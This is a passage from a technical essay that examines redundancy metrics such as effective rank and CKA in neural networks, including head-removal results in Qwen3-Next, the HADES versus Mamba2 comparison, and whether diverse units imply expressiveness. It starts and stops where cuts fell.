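Sun and colleagues found the opposite of HRank's pattern in the linear-attention heads of Qwen3-Next. About half of these heads had memory matrices with a threshold rank close to the maximum of 128, and the rest stayed far below it. The division was stable across prose, code and mathematical papers. They then removed each group in turn, without retraining, from the Instruct version of the model, which answers directly, and the Thinking version, which reasons at length first.

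They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K, and on a needle-in-a-haystack task, in which a model has to find one fact hidden in a long text.

| Model | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Needle in a haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 75.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Instruct | High-rank | 68.8% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Instruct | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 46.9% |
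| Thinking | None | 78.1% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Thinking | High-rank | 65.6% | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Thinking | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 43.8% |

All 18 accuracies are multiples of 1/32 after rounding, which suggests that each task had about 32 items. With 64 items, all 18 counts of correct answers would have had to be even. If there were 32, the Instruct model found 30 needles with all its heads, 29 without its high-rank heads and 15 without its low-rank heads.

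The gap between 29 and 15 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The gap between 30 and 29 is a single item, which is weak evidence that removing high-rank heads is harmless. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of about 12 percentage points to a loss of about 19.

In the Thinking model, removing the high-rank heads did clear damage, with needles found falling from 29 to 20. Removing the low-rank heads left 14, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 20 and 14 about one time in five. Adding up the three tasks gives a firmer comparison:

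| Items correct out of 96 | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All heads present | 86 | 85 |
| High-rank heads removed | 82 | 70 |
| Low-rank heads removed | 47 | 46 |

In both models, removing the low-rank heads did much more harm than removing the high-rank heads. But only the Instruct results fit Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the high-rank heads are largely redundant. The Thinking model writes much longer answers and may depend more on its memory, although Sun and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

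### The saturation hypothesis

Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads are saturated, meaning that they store every token and the stored items interfere with one another. They suggest that low-rank heads store only what is needed, in a few clean directions.

The arithmetic of linear attention shows how such interference could arise. In its simplest form, the memory is the sum of kᵢvᵢᵀ over all earlier tokens, where kᵢ is a token's key and vᵢ its value. Reading the memory with the key of token j, scaled to length 1, returns

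vⱼ + the sum over all other tokens i of (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ

The first term is the stored value and the rest is interference. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers can be mutually perpendicular, so the interference cannot vanish once the memory holds more than 128 tokens. For random keys of length 1, the average of (kᵢ·kⱼ)² is 1/128. After 2,048 tokens with unrelated values of equal size, the squared length of the interference is therefore about 16 times that of the value being read.

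Qwen3-Next reduces this problem by letting old items fade and by subtracting what the memory already returns for a key before storing a new value. Its high-rank heads may therefore have much less interference than this example suggests. Sun and colleagues did not measure how accurately either group of heads could read back a stored value, so saturation remains a hypothesis.

The same results would also fit if threshold rank mostly reflects how quickly a head's memory decays. Suppose the memory shrinks by half at each token, and the keys and values of different tokens are perpendicular. Its singular values are then proportional to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and 14 of them exceed 0.0001 times the largest. That count rises to 88 if the memory keeps 90% at each token, and to all 128 if it keeps 95%. Low-rank heads might then be the ones with short memories, which process the immediate context on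 which everything else depends.

Sun and colleagues' one worked example also fits this explanation. The model solved a problem about rotating a complex number without its high-rank heads, but when its low-rank heads were removed instead, it kept returning to whether 2 + (−3)i equals 2 − 3i. Comparing each head's forgetting rate with its rank would help distinguish the two explanations.

Sun and colleagues turned their finding into a pruning score that rises with a head's rank and with the sum of its memory's singular values. They remove the heads with the highest scores and report a 38.9% reduction in memory use. A pruning method based on HRank's premise would remove the lowest-scoring heads first.

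### Why both results can hold

The two studies apply the word "rank" to different objects.

| | HRank | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | A filter's response to one image | A head's memory at one moment |
| Rank | Ordinary rank, averaged over images | Singular values above 0.0001 times the largest |
| Training after removal | Yes | No |
| Units that did less damage when removed | Low-rank | High-rank |

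The choice of matrix probably matters most. The next layer receives a filter's whole feature map, so a low-rank map limits what that layer can use. From a Qwen3-Next head, the next layer receives only the vectors that the head's queries read from its memory. Much of what a high-rank memory holds may therefore never be retrieved, and a low-rank memory may still hold what the model needs.

The definitions differ less than their names suggest, since computing an ordinary rank numerically also requires a threshold. But an entropy-based effective rank could group the Qwen3-Next heads differently, and the removal results would not necessarily hold for those groups.

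HRank also fine-tuned its networks after removing filters, so its accuracies show which filters a network can learn to do without. Sun and colleagues tested heads without any further training, so Qwen3-Next might still recover from losing some of its low-rank heads if it were fine-tuned.

Both ranks measure the dimension within a single unit, so neither can show whether another unit could replace it. A low-rank head may be the only source of a signal the model needs, and removing it could then do more harm than removing a high-rank head that duplicates others.

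### Merging units with high CKA

CKA compares units, so it is a natural way to choose which ones to merge. None of the pruning studies above used CKA to choose units, but the arithmetic of merging shows when it should work.

For two convolutional filters, CKA is the squared correlation between their outputs, so it equals the share of one filter's variance that the other can predict. To merge filter y into filter x, an engineer replaces y's output with the best linear prediction from x and lets the next layer's weights absorb the change. If the next layer multiplies y by a weight w, the mean squared error in its input is

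w² × var(y) × (1 − CKA)

The error from merging is the squared outgoing weight times the variance times (1 − CKA), so CKA determines only the last factor. Suppose two candidates for merging both have a variance of 1. The first has a CKA of 0.99 with its partner and an outgoing weight of 10, which gives an error of 100 × 0.01 = 1. The second has a CKA of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 1, which gives an error of 0.5, so merging the more similar pair causes twice the error.

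Two attention heads with a CKA of exactly 1 can be merged without loss on the measured data. Their centred outputs differ only by a rotation and a scale factor, so the first head's block of the output projection can be adjusted to include the second head's contribution, with a constant added to correct the average. Averaging the two heads does not always work, because heads with exactly opposite outputs have a CKA of 1 but average to zero.

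When CKA is below 1, it is a poor estimate of what merging two heads would lose. In an earlier example, two heads with a CKA of 0.86 shared only 24% of their variance. Predicting each head's output from the other by linear regression gives the loss directly.

Li and colleagues tested six criteria for choosing filters to remove, one of which selects the filters whose weights are closest to those of the other filters in the layer. Of the six, this criterion gave the highest error on VGG16, an older image network, and the lowest on ResNet18 with half its computation removed. The evidence is indirect because the criterion measures similarity in weights, not CKA, and fine-tuning makes the criteria harder to compare. Still, the results don't suggest that overlap reliably identifies the best filters to remove.

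### Random subsets

In some layers, it hardly matters which units remain. Nanda and colleagues found that a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet50's second-to-last layer supported a classifier within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10. Random subsets of more than about a fifth of the neurons did nearly as well as the same number of top principal components, which capture the most variance possible for that number of components.

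Many neurons in a layer can be redundant even if hardly any two are alike. Suppose the outputs of 2,048 neurons vary equally along only 100 directions, and each neuron is a different random mixture of them. The average CKA between two neurons is then about 0.01. Yet almost any 100 neurons can reconstruct the other 1,948 exactly, because they span all 100 directions. The layer could therefore lose 95% of its neurons, but a pruning method that searched for similar pairs would find few to remove.

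An experiment by Nanda and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a ResNet50 with a penalty on correlations between neurons, which should reduce pairwise overlap, but random subsets of neurons worked about as well as they did without the penalty. The width of the layer mattered much more. When the layer had only eight neurons, a classifier needed more than 90% of them to approach full accuracy.

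These tests tolerate the removal of more neurons than simple deletion would, because a new classifier was trained on each subset. As Nanda and colleagues dropped more neurons, the errors became concentrated in a few classes, so a subset that keeps 95% of the overall accuracy may have become much worse at recognising some kinds of image.

### Removing one head or both

When units can substitute for one another, a score for a single unit cannot show whether it is safe to remove. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a simple example from a theoretical model of attention. If the data contain F hidden features and the trained layer has H heads, about H − F heads can be removed, leaving roughly one for each feature. With eight heads and three features, about five heads can be removed, provided the remaining heads still cover all three features.

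CHIP can choose the wrong set of filters because it scores each filter separately. Suppose a layer has two copies of filter A, with outputs of length 1, and two copies of an unrelated filter B, with outputs of length 1.1. Removing one copy of A lowers the sum of the singular values by 0.41, and removing one copy of B lowers it by 0.46. To remove two filters, CHIP takes the two with the lowest scores, which are both copies of A, so the layer loses A's pattern entirely. Adding their scores gives an estimated loss of about 0.83, but removing both lowers the sum by 1.41. Removing one copy of each filter would lower it by only 0.87 and keep both patterns.

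Two similar heads cannot always be removed, even one at a time. If the next layer adds their outputs, removing one head halves the signal. Either head can be removed only if the remaining signal is still large enough. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever a signal is at least 1, and two identical heads each supply 2. Removing one head leaves 2, which is enough, but removing both leaves 0. The sensitivity score also fails here, because a slight change to either head does not affect the answer, so both heads score zero even though they cannot both be removed.

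Compensation can produce the same pattern without any visible similarity. Later heads compute their queries and keys from vectors that include the earlier heads' contributions, so removing an earlier head can change what a later one attends to. Suppose a later head supplies whatever is missing from a signal of 2:

| Heads removed | Signal from two identical heads | Signal from a head and its backup |
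|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the intact network, the backup head's output matrix is all zeros, so its effective rank and CKA are undefined, and a researcher would probably dismiss it as inactive. The first head performs the whole task, yet removing it changes nothing. Measurements on the intact network cannot detect this relationship, because the backup becomes active only after the first head is removed.

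Normalisation can also compensate, though more crudely. Many transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the next layer, so removing one head can enlarge the others' contributions, as in the earlier Mamba2 example.

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work that learned gates over heads and found that a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads. The paper itself explains safe pruning by spare capacity. Performance on the task it studies depends mainly on the total size of the keys across all heads, so a layer whose total is larger than the task needs could lose some heads even if no two heads were alike.

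Testing every combination of removals is impractical. The translation model that Michel and colleagues studied has 288 heads, which form 41,328 pairs and many more groups of three or more. Voita and colleagues avoid this search by training their gates together, so that closing one gate changes the benefit of keeping the others open. A method that needs less computation is to remove one unit at a time and measure the rest again after each removal. In the example with two identical heads, measuring again after removing one would show that the other had become essential.

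## Mamba2 and HADES, one comparison examined

Besides removing units, researchers can test what redundancy means for performance by building a model with less of it and seeing whether the model does better. Shin and colleagues did this with HADES, their modification of Mamba2. They report that its filters have a higher effective rank and a lower mean off-diagonal CKA than Mamba2's, and that it performs about as well with 59% of the parameters. Even if both findings are right, the lower redundancy may not be why HADES performs about as well with fewer parameters.

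### How HADES works

A Mamba2 head computes a step size, Δ, for every token. It keeps a fraction exp(−cΔ) of its memory, where c is a learned positive number, and writes the new token with a strength proportional to Δ. With a larger step, the head discards its memory faster and gives the current token more weight, so it averages over fewer tokens.

The 370-million-parameter Mamba2 in the comparison has 48 layers of 32 heads, and every head processes every token. A HADES layer uses 16 filters for each token. Eight are shared filters, which are always active and use their step sizes unadjusted. The other eight are expert filters, which a router (a small learned layer) picks from 24 candidates. The router's inputs are the provisional step sizes and the difference between the token's vector and the average of all vectors so far. It also adjusts the step sizes of the experts it picks. Over about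 38,000 tokens, these adjustments were mostly positive, so the experts usually forget faster than they would without the adjustments.

According to the pseudocode and parameter counts, a HADES layer has 32 candidate step sizes but only 16 sets of values and gates, so its experts are not complete filters. The same 16 heads run at every token, and the router chooses the step sizes for eight of them. HADES has 150 million fewer parameters than Mamba2's 368 million because it has half as many complete heads.

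Training adds two penalties to the usual prediction loss. One discourages the router from giving very unequal scores to the candidates. The other, the diversity loss, discourages similar outputs. It scales each filter's output ŷ to length 1 and averages

(ŷᵢ·ŷⱼ − δᵢⱼ)²

over pairs of filters, where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For two different filters this is the squared cosine between their outputs. Each penalty has a weight of 0.001.

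### Effective rank of the frequency responses

On a text of T tokens, a head's computation can be written as a T × T matrix M, whose entries are the weights each token gives to earlier ones. Shin and colleagues convert M to frequencies with the Fourier transform F, as FMF⁻¹, and take the length of each row. Each length measures how strongly the head passes changes along the text at one frequency, from slow to fast. They then scale the lengths to remove differences in overall strength.

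The HADES paper plots the effective rank of the filters' frequency responses across layers, but does not define effective rank, specify the matrix used or give any values. The matrix probably has one row per filter and one column per frequency. The paper describes Mamba2's heads as collapsing into low-rank subspaces and HADES's effective rank as "noticeably higher". If the values are not normalised, the higher rank is striking, because HADES's 16 filters can reach at most 16, while Mamba2's 32 heads could reach 32.

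Part of Mamba2's low rank follows from its formula. If B and C are constant with a positive inner product, a head that keeps a fraction a of its memory at each token has a kernel proportional to 1, a, a² and so on. It multiplies the slowest changes by 1/(1 − a) and the fastest by 1/(1 + a). The first factor is 19 times the second when a = 0.9, and three times when a = 0.5. Such a head can only smooth its input, so any set of them will have broadly similar responses. Larger steps lower a and flatten the response, and the positive adjustments in HADES should have this effect.

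Other work also finds this smoothing. *Mitigating Over-Smoothing in Mamba2 via Spectral Domain Analysis* concludes that Mamba2 inherently favours low frequencies. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, examined the memories of five Mamba2 models. In the 370-million-parameter model, a single direction held a median of 92% of the energy in a head's memory. Across all five models, the strongest direction closely matched the average of what the layer writes. But the outputs were spread over about ten times as many directions as the memories, so smooth heads need not have simple outputs.

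They need not have duplicate outputs either. Row lengths measure how strongly a head passes each frequency but not its timing. A head that copies the previous token and one that copies the token five places back both pass all frequencies equally. A set of such heads would have an effective rank of 1 whatever its size, even though their outputs would be unrelated if the tokens were unrelated. The matrix M also leaves out the values, so two heads can have identical responses and still carry different information.

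A similar response to certain tokens also does not mean that heads do the same job. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied heads in Mamba2 that take large steps at the start of a text. Other heads take large steps both there and at line breaks. They respond much like the first group, but disabling them did not have the same effects. Changing the first group's step sizes changed the model's loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the same heads' outputs changed it by 1.5 to 7.3. The HADES router changes step sizes, so a large change in frequency response may have only a small effect on predictions.

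### CKA between the outputs

For CKA, Shin and colleagues use the filters' actual outputs at each token. They compute ordinary linear CKA, not the debiased version, and use the mean off-diagonal value as each layer's redundancy score. Their heatmap for Mamba2 shows many highly similar pairs, and the distribution for HADES lies closer to zero, but they again give no numbers.

Some of this difference could come from using tokens as samples. The paper does not state how many tokens were used to compute the CKA scores, but the sample texts in another of its analyses averaged about 1,500 tokens. With 1,500 tokens, unrelated heads with 64 equally strong output directions would score about 0.29 by chance if the correlation between neighbouring tokens' outputs were 0.9, and about 0.07 if it were 0.5. Mamba2's outputs change more slowly along the text than those of HADES's experts, so sampling error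 alone should make Mamba2 look more redundant.

Routing is also a difficulty because an expert has no output at tokens where the router did not pick it. Suppose two experts compute the same function, but one handles odd-numbered tokens and the other even-numbered ones. If the researcher fills the gaps with zeros and the outputs have mean zero, the CKA between the two experts is 0. The pseudocode instead keeps one output for each of the 16 heads, which avoids gaps but mixes several experts' step sizes in one output matrix. Shin and colleagues do not say which version they measured.

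### Scoring a model on what it was trained to do

HADES was trained with a diversity loss that penalises similarity between its filters' outputs, and CKA then measures how similar those outputs are. Low similarity in HADES may therefore show only that the penalty worked. Mamba2 was trained without this loss, so if its heads end up dissimilar, that may be because dividing the work among them helps the model predict text. Davari and colleagues found that training can change CKA greatly while accuracy hardly changes.

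The diversity loss differs from CKA, however. The pseudocode suggests that the loss compares filter outputs within each token, so it depends on the directions in which the filters write, whereas CKA does not. Filters that wrote the same pattern across tokens in perpendicular directions would have a diversity loss of 0 but a CKA of 1, so training HADES could have reduced the loss without lowering CKA.

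Penalising similar outputs reduces their similarity. *InstructMoLE* (2025), a paper on image generation, added such a penalty to a model with parallel experts and reduced the highest similarity between two experts' outputs from 0.960 to 0.477. Penalising similar weights is less reliable. *Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that this failed to reduce the overlap between experts' weights and in some cases more than doubled it.

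The effective rank of the frequency responses is less circular, because the diversity loss does not act on the responses directly. But the router and the step-size adjustments do, and they were designed to vary the responses. The higher effective rank is good evidence that this part of the design works as intended. The comparison does not include either measure for a HADES trained without the diversity loss, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from that loss and how much from the architecture.

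### Performance

Shin and colleagues trained both models on about 200 billion tokens of text and tested them on eight tasks. They later trained each model from three random starts. The last row of the table gives the average without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| | Mamba2, main run | HADES, main run | Mamba2, three runs | HADES, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 370M | 218M | 370M | 218M |
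| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 31.34 | 31.48 | 30.64 | 33.41 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 24.38 | 21.74 | 22.57 | 25.57 |
| Average accuracy, eight tasks | 41.63% | 42.91% | 42.06% | 42.37% |
| BoolQ accuracy | 53.88% | 58.84% | 54.63% | 59.67% |
| Average of the other seven | 39.88% | 40.64% | 40.27% | 39.88% |

Over three runs, HADES's lead in average accuracy shrinks from 1.28 points to 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.6. The lead comes entirely from BoolQ, and Mamba2 is slightly ahead on the other seven tasks. BoolQ is a poor basis for ranking these models because always answering "yes" would score about 62%, better than either. Mamba2 also has better perplexity on both texts, but with three runs each, neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

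HADES did better at finding a five-digit number hidden in a long text. It also kept its small lead among larger models trained on 30 billion tokens. A HADES with about 1 billion parameters averaged 52.9%, and the best 1.3-billion-parameter baseline averaged 52.5%. Shin and colleagues report no repeated runs at that size, and the 0.4-point gap is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs of the smaller HADES.

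Roughly equal task accuracy with 41% fewer parameters is still useful. HADES also ran 1.37 times as fast as Mamba2 and used correspondingly less memory. But judging by the perplexities, HADES may predict text somewhat worse, so "comparable" describes the results better than "superior", which the paper sometimes uses.

### What the ablations show

Shin and colleagues removed or replaced parts of HADES one at a time to find out which ones matter. They appear to have run each variant only once.

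| Version | Average accuracy | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HADES, main run | 42.91% | 31.48 |
| HADES, average of three runs | 42.37% | 33.41 |
| Without the diversity loss | 42.15% | 33.83 |
| Without the load-balance loss | 41.57% | 34.73 |
| Without step-size adjustments | 41.11% | 34.57 |
| Random choice of filters | 41.03% | 35.78 |
| Fixed set of filters, no routing | 42.21% | 34.55 |

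Removing the diversity loss lowers accuracy by 0.76 points and raises perplexity by 2.35 compared with the main run. The changes shrink to 0.22 and 0.42 when the comparison is with the average of three runs. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation across HADES runs of about 0.9 points in accuracy and 3.0 in perplexity, so a single run without the diversity loss cannot show whether the loss helps.

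The main run was probably lucky. Its average accuracy is higher than that of any of the 16 alternative designs and settings in the paper, and higher than the three-run average for the same design. Small changes to the settings had larger effects than removing the diversity loss. Raising the strength of the step-size adjustments from 0.25 to 0.35 lowered the average by about 2 points, and using 24 filters instead of 16 lowered it by slightly more.

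The fixed version is the most informative because it always uses the same filters and has no routing, which makes it close to a Mamba2 with half the heads. Its average of 42.21% is slightly above the full Mamba2's three-run average of 42.06%. So on these tasks, halving the number of heads may account for most of HADES's saving, even without routing. If so, Mamba2 had more heads than the tasks required. That would fit Shin and colleagues' claim that Mamba2 is redundant, but not their claim that HADES is efficient because its filters are more varied. Without a CKA score for the fixed version, we can't tell whether its filters overlap less than Mamba2's.

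HADES's filters respond to a wider range of frequencies than Mamba2's and probably have less similar outputs, and HADES reaches similar task accuracy with fewer parameters. The results do not show that the variety among its filters caused the accuracy. They give even less support to the claim that HADES is more expressive, because expressiveness concerns which functions an architecture can represent, and all these measurements describe trained models.

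### An experiment that would isolate overlap

Mamba2 and HADES differ in at least five ways that could affect the similarity scores, the performance or both.

| Difference | Mamba2 | HADES | Comparison that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads active at each token | 32 | 16 | Equal numbers of heads |
| Parameters | 370M | 218M | Equal sizes |
| Step sizes | Set by each head | Partly chosen and adjusted by a router | Same step-size rule in both |
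| Penalty on similar outputs | None | Weight 0.001 | Same model with and without it |
| Samples for CKA | Slowly changing outputs | Faster-changing outputs | One token from each of many texts |

Matching HADES to Mamba2 by parameter count alone is awkward. Shin and colleagues needed 90 layers to build a HADES model with 370 million parameters, and they report only its speed and memory use.

A cleaner experiment would add only the diversity loss to Mamba2, leaving its heads, parameters and step-size rule unchanged. Researchers would train the model with several weights on the penalty, including zero, and use the same random starts for each. If overlap between heads harms performance, prediction should improve as the penalty reduces that overlap, at least until the penalty interferes with learning. A second set of runs, with 16 heads and the HADES router, would show whether the penalty matters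 more with routing.

The researchers should also measure overlap in a way the penalty does not directly reward, such as how well the other heads together predict each head's output on new text. This would detect a model that had only moved the same patterns into perpendicular directions.

Qiao and Mahdavi (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE*. They adapted a language model by training small added modules, again called experts, and penalised the squared cosine between the experts' outputs, as HADES does. With everything else unchanged, the penalty raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 87.69% to 88.20% and improved it in each of three runs. The squared cosines fell by 5% to 17%.

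Even that result does not show that lower overlap caused the gain. The squared cosines were below 0.05 before the penalty, so there was little overlap to remove. A different penalty, on weights the experts share rather than on the similarity of their outputs, raised accuracy almost as much, to 88.14%.

In other work, training parts of a network to differ has had mixed effects. *SAMoRA* (2026), also on adapting language models, found that a moderate penalty worked best. Accuracy was 83.20% without the penalty and 79.35% when it was ten times stronger than the best setting. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) tested constraints that make rows of weights perpendicular, and prediction was slightly worse under the strictest one from every random start. In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026), separating experts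 by the subject of the text improved performance, but doing so without meaningful subject labels made it worse. What the parts specialise in may therefore matter more than how much they differ.

For HADES, three runs per version would not be enough. If removing the diversity loss really lowers performance by 0.76 points and runs vary as much as the reported standard errors imply, about 20 runs of each version would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Using the same random starts for both versions could reduce that number, but only if a start that suits one version also tends to suit the other.

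## Whether low redundancy means a more expressive model

Shin and colleagues took the more varied filters of HADES as evidence that it is more expressive than Mamba2. Researchers in other fields reason in the same way. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) states of matrices in general that "the higher the rank, the less redundancy, the more information is contained". *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on pathology images with the same title as the attention-matrix study mentioned earlier, treats a higher effective rank as a sign of richer information.

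Inferring expressiveness (the range of functions that an architecture can represent) from effective rank or CKA requires the first three of these claims, and inferring that the model will also perform better requires all four.

1. Higher effective rank, or lower CKA between units, means that the outputs contain more independent directions.
2. More independent directions allow the network to represent more functions.
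3. Measurements of one trained model show what its architecture can represent.
4. An architecture that can represent more functions performs better.

### From scores to independent directions

Effective rank can rise while the number of independent directions falls. An output matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has four independent directions and an effective rank of 2.2. One with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 0 has three directions and an effective rank of 3. A later layer can extract four separate patterns from the first matrix but only three from the second.

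Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, found a similar pattern in image networks trained on synthetic pictures, which were generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. Kakati measured how well a linear readout could recover the factors from the network's features at each stage of training. In nine of ten runs this readability rose, then fell sharply and never regained its peak. Over the same period RankMe, the entropy effective rank of the uncentred features, went up. Two combinations of the factors stayed almost perfectly readable, while a third became much harder to read. Part of the rise in RankMe came from a fall in the average feature vector's share of the spectrum, but the effective rank of the centred features still rose in 11 of the 13 declining runs that Kakati checked.

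An additional direction may also be useless. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) describes a maze task in which some methods learned little more than the two coordinates of the agent's position, and had both low effective rank and poor results. But it also notes that a network could reach full rank by keeping those coordinates and enlarging some irrelevant features.

Low CKA is also an unreliable sign of low redundancy, because a head can have a CKA of 0.06 with each of sixteen others and still be fully predictable from them together.

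### From directions to functions

For a linear readout, more directions do allow more functions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, base their case for effective rank on this. Let Z be a matrix of centred features with one row per image, and Y the centred table of correct answers. A linear readout predicts ZW for some weight matrix W, and ZW cannot have a higher rank than Z. By the Eckart–Young theorem, any prediction of rank R leaves a squared error of at least

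σ²_{R+1} + σ²_{R+2} + …

where the σ are the singular values of Y in decreasing order. With ten equally common classes, Y has nine equal singular values, so features of rank 4 leave at least 5/9 of the variance in the labels unexplained.

Garrido and colleagues also rely on a theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965. If 20 points in general position get random yes-or-no labels, the probability that a linear readout without an offset can separate the two groups is 1% in five dimensions and 50% in ten.

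Both results concern ordinary rank. Garrido and colleagues treat effective rank as a smooth version of it and conclude that, within one training method, the model with the higher effective rank will fit its training data better. The matrices with four and three directions show that their conclusion does not follow. A bound on squared error also does not limit accuracy. If a network places ten classes evenly around a circle, its features have rank 2, but a linear readout can classify every image correctly by scoring each class by how closely the features point towards its place on the circle.

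A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they can create new directions from old ones. Cirrincione emphasises that a transformer's feed-forward layers can produce directions outside the span of the original token vectors, which attention layers cannot. Even when all outputs lie along a single line, each token can have a different value, and a nonlinear layer can turn those values into many patterns. But when different tokens receive the same vector, no later calculation on that vector alone can tell them apart. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that a network made only of attention layers approaches a state like this very quickly as depth increases. Cirrincione shows that the usual step of adding each layer's output to its input prevents this for almost all inputs.

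### A theorem about the rank of attention heads

A much stronger result exists for attention. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) found a simple function that one wide head can compute but that takes an enormous number of narrow heads to match. Their paper, *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, appeared at ICLR 2025 as *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*.

The function is nearest-neighbour search. It takes target points x₁, …, x_N and a source point y, all at distance 1 from the origin in d dimensions, and returns the target closest to y. Since |xᵢ − y|² = 2 − 2xᵢ·y, the closest target is the one with the largest inner product with y. An attention head can compute these inner products if its queries and keys have all d dimensions. Multiplying them by a large constant then makes the softmax put nearly all the weight on the largest. For example, if two targets have inner products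 of 0.2 and 0.1 with y and the constant is 100, the closer target receives a weight of 0.99995. One such head can approximate the function to any accuracy, for any number of targets.

The lower bound concerns heads of rank r, meaning that each head sees only r numbers about each target. It assumes exactly two targets, drawn at random but always perpendicular to each other, and a source drawn uniformly from the sphere. The heads are otherwise very flexible. Their attention weights can be any function of the source and those r numbers, and their value matrices can have full rank. Amsel and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at least ε in two situations, where c, c′, C and C′ are fixed constants:

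| | High accuracy | High dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | r ≤ d − 3 and ε ≤ c/(d + 1) | d ≥ 5 and ε ≥ c′/(d − 2e²r) |
| Number of heads is at most | C · 2^(d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r)) | ½ · (d / (2e(r + C′/ε)))^(C′/ε) |

For comparison, a head that simply averages the two targets has an error of 0.5.

For the original transformer, with d = 512 and r = 64, the high-accuracy bound is C · 2²⁵² heads, far more than anyone could build. But that bound applies only to errors below c/513, and it becomes trivial once r reaches half of d. The high-dimension bound covers larger errors, but it grows only as a power of d/r and is useful only if d is more than about 15 times r. Llama 3.1 8B meets that condition, with d = 4,096 and r = 128, but the original transformer does not. For a version of the function that favours one target by a fixed amount, Amsel and colleagues prove an exponential bound that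 still holds when r is 99% of d, provided that the heads' value matrices are not exponentially large.

Their experiments, which trained standard transformers to find the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions, agree with the theory. One-layer models with full-rank heads (rank 64) learned the task. A layer with 128 heads of rank 32 failed, although it had 64 times as many parameters as a single full-rank head. Adding layers helped low-rank heads but did not close the gap.

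This is good evidence that rank can limit expressiveness, but the rank in the theorem is the width of a head's queries and keys, which a designer chooses before training. Effective rank describes the outputs the head produces afterwards. The two can differ widely, even in nearest-neighbour search. For example, a rank-1 head could compare the source with two perpendicular targets along one random direction, then copy the chosen target unchanged. In 64 dimensions, it picks the closer target about 53% of the time. A full-rank head always picks correctly, but both heads' outputs are spread equally over all 64 directions, so both have an output effective rank of 64.

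The theorem also does not support using many diverse heads. Standard implementations divide a fixed width among the heads, so each additional head makes all of them narrower. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* reports that adding heads can severely reduce accuracy on certain tasks because of this narrowing.

### One trained model and its architecture

Expressiveness concerns all the functions an architecture could compute with different weights, and a trained model computes only one of them. A high measured rank shows that the architecture can produce at least that many directions on those inputs, but a low rank doesn't set an upper limit, because the same architecture might use many more with different weights. *Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of walking robots, makes a related distinction between the rank of a network's weights, as a check on available capacity, and the rank of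 its features, which can collapse even when the weights have high rank.

Training settings can change the measured rank even when the architecture stays the same. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 language models of 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the amount of text, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They measured the effective rank of the matrix that turns a model's final vectors into word predictions. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Larger batches consistently raised effective rank and lower weight decay reduced it, but neither change had a consistent effect on performance.

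Effective rank may also depend little on how many directions a task requires. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) compared networks trained on tasks that required between 1 and 64 directions. The lowest effective rank in a network had a correlation of only 0.004 with the rank of its task. The paper attributes the loss of rank to depth and activation functions, so effective rank did reflect the architecture.

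The untrained model is a problem for the view that diversity means expressiveness. Earlier measurements of Llama 3.1 8B showed that heads' keys are hardest to predict from one another before training, so a model that has learned nothing would score higher on this measure than the trained one. Yet the two models have the same architecture and therefore the same expressiveness.

A recommendation system provides an equally clear case with two trained models. RankMixer, which ranks items such as songs or videos for a user, rearranges the data into 16 partial views and processes each with its own small feed-forward network. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CC-RankMixer*, changed only how these networks learn. During training, all 16 share a central weight matrix, and each network multiplies every entry by a factor of its own:

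W_h = W_c ⊙ (1 + Δ_h)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. After training, the engineers carry out the multiplication and store 16 ordinary matrices. If no entry of W_c is zero, a suitable Δ_h can produce any W_h, so the feed-forward networks can represent the same functions under either training method. Yet with the new method, the mean CKA between the 16 views rose from 0.30 to 0.39, and the lowest CKA between any two rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

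Accuracy improved on three of four datasets. AUC in the table is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a song the user clicked on, above a negative one. Log loss penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better.

| Dataset | AUC, RankMixer | AUC, new method | Log loss, RankMixer | Log loss, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 0.8052 | 0.8131 | 0.5079 | 0.4989 |
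| Film ratings | 0.7856 | 0.7880 | 0.5539 | 0.5517 |
| Music | 0.7119 | 0.7245 | 0.6190 | 0.6103 |
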